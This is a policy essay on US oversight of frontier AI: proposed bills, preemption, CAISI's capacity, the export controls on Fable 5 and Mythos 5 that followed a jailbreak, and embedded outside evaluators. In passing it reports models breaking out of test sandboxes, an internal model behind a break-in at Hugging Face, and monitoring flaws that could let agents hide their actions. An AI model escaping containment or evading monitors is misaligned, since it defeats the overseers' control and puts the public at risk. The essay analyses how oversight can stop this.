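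Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would improve on unpublished criteria, since developers could at least learn what they had to show. But requiring approval only at release can't prevent accidents during testing, which is when the July break-in happened.

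The SAFE AI Act would deal with that problem directly by having government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues take this to mean that CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which they call a very long wait given the pace of AI development.

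The AI Kill Switch Act, which does not cover internal use, shows why such coverage matters. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not cover the breach that prompted it.

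Private verifiers spare the government from hiring all the experts itself, but a firm that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to fail its model. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently worried about this, since the July version would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers remained independent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing another plan that relies on private assessors, notes that there are only about five frontier labs. Government testing could be faster and more independent at that scale than building a new industry of assessors. This seems right for now, because a market works best with many buyers, and a verifier with five possible clients can't risk offending any of them.

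Two other plans assign these functions to different bodies. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write standards for the most dangerous systems, and both government and independent experts to test those systems. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. A judge would protect companies from political favouritism better than a minister would, but would need to understand the evidence quickly. The draft would also stop every other federal body from suspending a model.

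### Government standards or self-regulation

The case against self-regulation is partly about motive. Representative Sara Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself, and complains that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Schiff calls voluntary self-regulation "difficult to sustain" because competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

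Trump prefers self-policing and is suspicious of calls for regulation. He asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would drive them into bankruptcy, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies sometimes ask for rules because the rules will hurt smaller rivals more, but the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would apply only to companies that spend billions on AI, so few small rivals would bear them. If the rules would hurt the companies asking for them, the request is evidence that those companies take the danger seriously.

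Kupor makes a better objection, which is that if American companies slow down, foreign adversaries will continue. This is a reason to avoid pointless delays, and perhaps to seek an agreement with China, but it doesn't favour self-regulation. A company that slows down voluntarily loses just as much ground to a Chinese competitor as one that is required to. A rule against using insecure sandboxes to test AI models that can hack also wouldn't help China much.

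The most serious difficulty for government standards is that methods for testing AI are immature. A method written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2027, and engineers might then spend their time satisfying an obsolete test while a new danger went unexamined. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favours licensed verifiers over technical standards fixed in law, partly because verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes.

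This objection applies much more to testing methods than to the level of risk the public should have to accept. Engineers know best how to measure whether an agent can escape a sandbox, but that expertise gives them no special right to decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable for people outside the company. Governments should therefore set the acceptable level of risk and the burden of proof, and leave the choice of tests to evaluators who can revise it every few months. If nobody can yet show that a model meets the required level, that is an argument for restricting its use until somebody can.

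Governments can still set the acceptable level of risk badly. Officials may be too timid or too eager to please a president, and the secret federal framework shows the danger of giving them discretion without published criteria. But voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, a power they don't have over a company's board.

### One national regulator or many states

Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from imposing stricter rules, or a floor, which replaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force.

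For about eighteen months, Republican leaders and much of the technology industry tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have preempted state rules for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it could have displaced all three frontier laws. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

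The FRONTIER Act's July version narrowed the preemption of stronger state laws to those on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's November 19 revision made the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed. Neither of the other two bills would preempt stronger state laws.

Industry's main argument for a ceiling is the cost of meeting fifty sets of rules. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most laws in such counts concern matters such as deepfakes or hiring. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and those laws define the danger almost identically, so a developer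 can comply with all three by meeting the strictest version of each requirement.

Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gives a better example of conflict in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the stricter rule. If states made contradictory demands about frontier models, such as one requiring a developer to delete an escaped agent's records and another requiring it to keep them, Congress would need to settle the matter. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, replied to Schruers that ordinary law already lets a federal rule prevail in a direct conflict.

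A stronger argument for a national regulator is that one state's rules can affect people who have no vote there. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training also affects people in Utah. A catastrophe would cross state lines too, and only the federal government has the intelligence agencies to judge whether foreign spies are trying to steal a model's weights. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, agrees that catastrophic risks across state lines are a federal matter, but he wants states to keep authority over subjects such as children's safety and fraud.

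All this supports giving the federal government the main job of testing and restricting models, but not forbidding states to act while that job remains undone. Blocking state laws without a federal replacement would leave even Californians without the protection they now have. Fiefia's complaint about the three-year freeze, that "three years is a lifetime in AI", applies to a weak federal standard as well as to an absent one. In June, Anthropic similarly wrote that states should keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law, though its own draft bill would override some state laws.

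A floor seems better, at least until a federal regulator has shown that it can do the work. Developers would still face different rules in different states, which Schruers objects to, but Congress could reduce those differences by copying the strongest state requirements into federal law, as Butler suggests. The politics now favour a floor too. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and six states elected new Democratic governors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) suggests that the states may still move faster than Congress.

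## Capacity: institutions given duties they cannot perform

Congress could make one federal body responsible for testing and restricting frontier models, but that body would still need the means to do the job. Giving an institution a duty without the means to perform it can even do harm, because other people stop watching for a danger once they believe someone competent is watching.

### What inability does to a duty

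Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. On a simple reading, this principle would release an agency from its duty if the legislature gave it a task but no staff. It would also release people who make themselves unable to perform their duties. In a 1984 article, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a man called Adams who promises to meet a friend at six o'clock. At five, Adams goes to a cinema more than an hour from the meeting place. He can no longer keep his promise, but it would be strange if going to the cinema had freed him from it.

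Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that the principle isn't strictly true. Its defenders can reply that Adams broke a different duty, the duty not to make himself unable to fulfil the first. On both views, he did something wrong at five o'clock and should still call his friend.

Suppose a state law requires an inspector to check forty dams a year, but the state gives her enough money for only ten. Because she can't check all forty this year, she has no duty to do so, and she isn't to blame for the shortfall provided she didn't waste the money. But people still live below the other thirty dams, so she should inspect the ten most dangerous, ask for a larger budget, and tell the legislature and the towns which dams nobody has checked. If the money never comes, she should try to hand the rest of the work to someone who can do it. A small budget is hardly ever an excuse for not telling people about the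 unchecked dams, since telling them costs almost nothing.

An inspector who has the money to check forty dams but visits only ten is unwilling, not unable. If she sets out for the eleventh and the governor orders her back because a donor owns it, someone else has prevented her. The cases look alike from outside because the dam goes unchecked in each, and an unwilling institution will usually claim to be unable. A useful test is to ask what would happen if the institution sincerely tried. The remedies also differ. A larger budget won't make an unwilling inspector visit more dams, and replacing her won't help if the governor would give her successor the same order.

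### The five parts of capacity

An institution's capacity consists of the legal power, expertise, money, information and independence it needs to perform its duty. The dam inspector could lack any one of these and have the rest. She may find a crack but have no legal power to make the owner lower the water. She may have that power but be unable to tell a dangerous crack from a harmless one. She may have the expertise but no money for travel. The owner may refuse to share readings from the instruments inside the dam. Or she may lack independence because her department earns its income by selling the water and its director does not want to hear about cracks.

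Some parts of capacity can help to supply others. Money buys expertise, within limits, and legal power can force an owner to hand over records. Independence is harder to supply, and its absence is harder to notice because an inspector still produces reports when her director edits them.

### CAISI and AISI

CAISI's main strength is its expertise. Transformer reports that its staff includes some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But the staff is small. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies.

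Britain's AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The estimates probably differ because Transformer counts a $10 million federal loan to CAISI, spread over two years. Both ratios imply an AISI budget of roughly $80–90 million.

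AISI's extra money may have helped it find more weaknesses than CAISI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence, since developers choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported in confidence.

Neither body can give orders to developers. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out, so a hostile administration could shut it down without asking Congress. Its access to information is just as insecure, because it depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

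CAISI's biggest loss has been in independence. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, would take over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

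Officials have also stopped CAISI from publishing much of what it finds. In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's June 2 order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, soon asked them to reconsider. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) credits CAISI's earlier reports with exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and so helping American businesses avoid them. At least one assessment has still appeared since the June instruction. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman writing to the Commerce Secretary in August, cites a joint CAISI and AISI assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, that was posted on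 NIST's website in July.

CAISI had the capacity to publish its assessments, since its staff went on testing models, but its superiors stopped it from doing so. A bigger budget would not solve that problem. There are good reasons to keep some results about hacking secret, but they don't justify withholding every assessment.

CAISI has since become less separate from the White House. By October, the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and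 money. The British case gives them some support, because AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and this seems to give AISI more influence in government. Such closeness is harmless if the officials above an agency can't bury findings they dislike, but CAISI has very little protection against that.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *Redeploying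 Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) together describe most of the events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a jailbreak for Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Officials tell Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, with a 90-minute deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives at 5:21 p.m., and both models are offline by 10 p.m. |
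| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the day after they ended.

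Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

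The government disclosed much less. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence in China or Russia would use the models. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave a different account, saying that Anthropic's chief executive had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it (Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

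Lutnick signed the letter, but it is unclear whose judgment it reflected. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision and said the law didn't require them to.

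Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was CAISI's view in June, its evaluation was a poor basis for an emergency order. Something else may have mattered more, since Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had extended access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the administration had approved, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, of links to China.

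### Whether the government had the right instrument

In June, the US government showed that it can stop a frontier model quickly. Little more than a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review.

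But Kessler's bureau was using a tool normally used for another purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, and has regularly done so to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Applied to an online service with hundreds of millions of users, such a letter shut out every foreigner and, in practice, every American too. The legal basis is also doubtful, because people who use a model over the internet never receive a copy of it, and experts told Reuters that export rules don't control remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23.

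Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. They would also do little about an accident in a developer's own laboratory, such as the one at OpenAI a few weeks later.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) concludes that the government had only blunt tools and no trusted process for checking the jailbreak claim. Just Security suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no tools except one-off private orders. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts safety efforts abroad.

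The best feature of the June order was its speed, which a better instrument would keep. If the jailbreak had exposed the model's full hacking ability, shutting the model down the same evening would have been justified. Even on weak evidence, a pause of a few days while CAISI tested the claim would have been defensible. Blocking public access for 18 days without publishing a finding was much harder to defend.

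### Two regulators that failed

Regulators in other industries have had clear legal duties and still failed for lack of capacity.

Until 2010, the US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service both regulated offshore drilling and collected royalties from the drilling companies. On April 20 of that year, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that collecting revenue had come to dominate the service's work at the expense of safety. Royalties worth billions of dollars a year gave politicians in both parties a reason to want more drilling and little reason to pay for stricter inspection.

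The commission also found that the service lacked money and training in petroleum engineering. Its resources were at their lowest in the mid-1990s, as companies were moving into deeper water. In 2010 it had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. It had the legal power to order a company to stop drilling, but it didn't know what to require of companies. For example, it had no rule on how to carry out the pressure test that the rig's crew misread hours before the explosion.

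After the spill, the Interior Department split the service into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. CAISI may have a milder version of the same conflict. Its parent, the Commerce Department, exists mainly to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI for that reason.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more expertise, but it delegated much of the work of certifying new aircraft to the manufacturers' own employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. A panel of international aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little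 about the software to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees who checked the aircraft for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. It also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. So the agency lacked information about MCAS and was not fully independent of the company it regulated.

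Inability doesn't fully explain the FAA's failure, however. After the first crash, the agency was either unwilling to ground the MAX or badly mistaken about how long it could wait. Its staff estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA then had the information and the legal power to ground the aircraft, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, two days after China did.

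Delegation is especially risky in AI oversight because several plans rely on private verifiers or on developers' own tests. An agency can safely rely on this work only if it keeps enough experts of its own to notice errors in it. Otherwise, the agency becomes less able to check outside work with each task it delegates.

### Whether to assign a duty before the capacity exists

Legislators can give an agency a duty before or after building its capacity to perform it. Assigning the duty first has a political advantage, because officials can cite a legal duty when they ask for money, and voters know whom to blame if the work doesn't get done. CAISI has no such duty in law, and its regular budget has not grown for three years, although the systems it tests have become far more dangerous. This suggests that legislators who wait for an agency to gain capacity before assigning it a duty will wait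 indefinitely.

The case for building capacity before assigning duties is that a duty nobody can perform gives false assurance. Suppose a law required CAISI to approve every frontier model within 30 days but left its budget at $10 million. Its testers would either hold up models they hadn't had time to study or approve them without proper tests. Such an approval is worse than none, because hospitals and power companies may relax their own precautions in response. Assigning duties first also doesn't guarantee funding. The Minerals Management Service had its duties for 28 years, and they did not lead Congress to pay for enough inspectors.

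A sensible compromise is to immediately assign the agency the duties it can already perform and set dates for the rest. Congress could require CAISI now to test the few most capable models and publish a list of those it has not tested. CAISI could gain the power to approve or block a release once it had a set number of qualified staff, and Congress could name another body to hold that power until then. The European Union similarly delayed the Commission's enforcement powers, and an interim body could have covered the year before they took effect.

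Money should be the easiest part of capacity to supply. A House bill that would establish CAISI in law provides $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026, about 650 times the $100 million. Congress could easily appropriate that amount or collect it from developers. So when CAISI lacks the staff to test a model, it is mostly because Congress is unwilling to pay for them.

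### Proposals for a statutory review agency

Rasser wants Congress to make CAISI the technical core of a permanent review agency. He argues that Congress must create both an evaluator and the authority to act on its findings, two things that were conflated in the June episode. Officials who lack that authority reach for emergency powers designed for something else, even if they have an evaluator. If they have the authority but no evaluator, they issue orders that nobody has tested against the facts.

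His agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an acute and credible threat, it could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and then impose temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless it justified them in writing within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay on the government throughout, and courts could review the result. The agency could also match the remedy to the problem, so a narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and monitoring.

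Under these rules, the government could still have restricted Fable 5 in June, but it would have had to validate Amazon's claim before keeping the restrictions in place. Rasser's burden of proof is more debatable for unreleased models, because it may be impossible to prove within 30 days that a new model is dangerous, and the developer knows much more about the model than the government does. It would be better for the government to bear the burden when it withdraws a model that people already rely on, and for the developer to bear it before a release.

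Other proposals differ mainly on where to put CAISI. The House bill would keep it inside NIST for now and order a study of moving it to another part of the Commerce Department or making it a separate office there. The Great American AI Act would have moved it out of NIST, authorised $100 million and had it license private auditors. Some members of Congress have considered the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and experience of national security work. Moving CAISI there would ease the conflict between its work and the Commerce Department's role in promoting trade, but might make CAISI more secretive.

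Critics usually object that the industry would capture any such agency, or that a president would politicise it. OpenAI has asked for more resources for CAISI, and Anthropic wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, so the suspicion of capture is reasonable. Rasser replies that the current arrangement is also open to capture, because one company's untested claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, protected funding and mandatory written findings.

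Fixed terms may be the weakest of these protections, because the Supreme Court has recently widened presidents' power to dismiss the heads of agencies. Written findings are probably the strongest, at least if the law requires the agency to publish a summary by a set date. A president could still dismiss a director whose conclusions were unwelcome, as the White House dismissed Burns, but the public would be more likely to learn what the conclusions were.

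## Shared and overlapping duties

Even a well-funded CAISI would be one of several bodies testing frontier models. Developers test their own models, AISI tests some of these models in Britain, and since October 2026 two developers have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. More testers don't always make people safer, and some ways of sharing a task are worse than giving it to one careful institution.

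### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to ask what each official did and could have known. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that person may have known nothing, and blaming the whole organisation, because the people who did most of the damage can then hide among the rest.

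He was writing about blame, but the problem also arises before any harm occurs. Before the Hugging Face break-in, each OpenAI team that saw part of the trouble could assume that the larger danger was someone else's responsibility.

Institutions can share a task in two ways. They have a joint duty if they must complete it together because none can do it alone, as when two paramedics carry a stretcher. They have parallel duties if each must do the whole task whatever the others do. In British breast screening, for example, two readers examine each mammogram, and the second must look carefully even if she knows the first is excellent.

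A gap is a task that nobody is responsible for because it falls between neighbouring duties. For example, if paramedics' duty ends at the hospital door and nurses' duty begins at the bed, a patient can die in the corridor because nobody has a duty to treat them there.

Vague wording can easily leave a gap in a shared duty. For example, a law might say that a developer and its testing partner "shall together ensure" that a test environment has no internet connection. If the duty is joint, each company may check only its own half of the system and assume that the other half is fine, whereas parallel duties would require each to check the whole connection. Anthropic's July incidents, in which a misunderstanding with a partner left an internet connection open, suggest that lawmakers should specify which kind of duty they mean.

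### The case for redundancy

In a 1969 article on duplication and overlap, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments could become more reliable by giving two agencies the same job, just as engineers install spare parts to make a machine more reliable than any one of its components. Administrative reformers have traditionally treated such duplication as a waste of money. Landau pointed out that the US Constitution is full of overlap, with two legislative chambers, a presidential veto and courts that can strike down enacted laws.

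If three evaluators each miss 10% of dangers and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same danger only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

But overlapping evaluations give this much protection only if the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. In January 1986, cold weather stiffened both rubber seals in a booster joint of the space shuttle *Challenger*, so the second seal did not hold when the first failed. Suppose a shared cause makes all three evaluators miss 5% of dangers. If they also miss 0.1% of the remaining 95%, they miss about 5.1% in total. Adding a fourth evaluator with the same weakness would lower this only to 5.0%, whereas making the shared cause half as frequent would lower it to 2.6%.

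Evaluators may also work less hard because the others exist. If three evaluators each relax enough to independently miss half of all dangers, 12.5% of dangers will get past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

| Arrangement | Dangers that every check misses |
|---|---|
| One careful check | 10% |
| Three careful checks with unrelated mistakes | 0.1% |
| Three careful checks with a shared cause of failure | 5.1% |
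| Three careless checks with unrelated mistakes | 12.5% |

All these figures apply only if a single warning is enough to stop a model. If a regulator acts only when all three careful evaluators agree, it will fail to stop about 27% of dangerous models, which is much worse than relying on one of them. But if any evaluator can block a model, and each wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, the three together will block about 14% of safe models. That seems tolerable for a pause of a few days but not for a permanent ban.

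### Why more checkers may do less checking

In 2003, the political scientist Michael Ting published a mathematical model of redundancy in which agencies choose how hard to work. A legislature decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies may not share its goals. Each agency bears the burden of its own effort, but if any of them succeeds, they all get the result. Ting found that extra agencies can help a legislature whose agencies don't share its goals. They help less if even one agency has goals close to the legislature's, since that agency might have done the job by itself.

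A simpler example shows how the 12.5% in the table could arise. Suppose careful testing costs an evaluator $2 million and lowers its chance of missing a danger from 50% to 10%, and the evaluator values catching the danger at $10 million. If it works alone, the extra 40 percentage points are worth $4 million, so it tests carefully. If two other evaluators each miss half of all dangers, its care matters only in the 25% of cases that both miss, so the care is worth only $1 million and the evaluator relaxes. If the others are careful, its care is worth even less. All three therefore relax and together miss 12.5% of dangers, although each would have been careful alone.

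The evaluators in this example care only whether somebody catches the danger. They would have a stronger reason to be careful if each also had to answer for what they missed. Airport security agencies insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to find out which screeners notice them. A regulator could likewise plant known faults in the records evaluators examine and publish how many each evaluator found.

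After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some people proposed protecting nuclear facilities with more guards. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, warned in a 2004 article that guards may shirk because they expect others to act, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks. A new guard could also be a traitor. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. If one guard in a thousand is a traitor, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one.

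All three of Sagan's worries apply to AI. A developer might run a more dangerous test because outside evaluators are present, and each evaluator with access to a model's weights or code is another person who could leak or steal them. His argument supports limiting what each evaluator can copy or take away more than it supports having no evaluators.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

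In the past, most outside evaluators tested a model remotely, shortly before its release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this approach misses risks that depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. Embedded evaluators instead work in the developer's offices, with some of the access its employees have.

An early trial at OpenAI suggests that outside evaluators can find what a company has missed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11, 2026. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page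 report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to say if it had.

Anthropic offered better terms in October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted.

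Other evaluators working with Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. The table summarises the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
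|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
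| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to that, though OpenAI intends to allow more in early 2027. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

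The ban on publishing results about internal models is particularly unfortunate because an internal model was behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. Under these terms, Transluce could have studied that model but could not have published its findings. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The four assessors mostly examine different subjects, so they provide little of the redundancy that Landau recommended. Apollo and METR may both look for misbehaviour during training. On most other questions, if one assessor misses a danger, the other three won't notice it because they aren't looking for it. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

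### Failures the evaluators share

Both companies decide whom to invite and what to show them. If OpenAI left a training run out of the records it provided, all four assessors would probably miss it. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused. This is a useful safeguard, but Transluce can only ask for records it knows or suspects exist.

Employees could tell the assessors what is missing. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. An engineer who knows about the dismissals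 may decide to say nothing to any of the four.

The evaluators also share a reason to avoid offending the companies they review. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator whose charitable funder has also invested in the company under review. During the review, the company offers him a job at four times his salary, and he fears that criticism would lose him both the job and future access. The example is exaggerated, but it shows how a company could influence an evaluator without paying for the evaluation.

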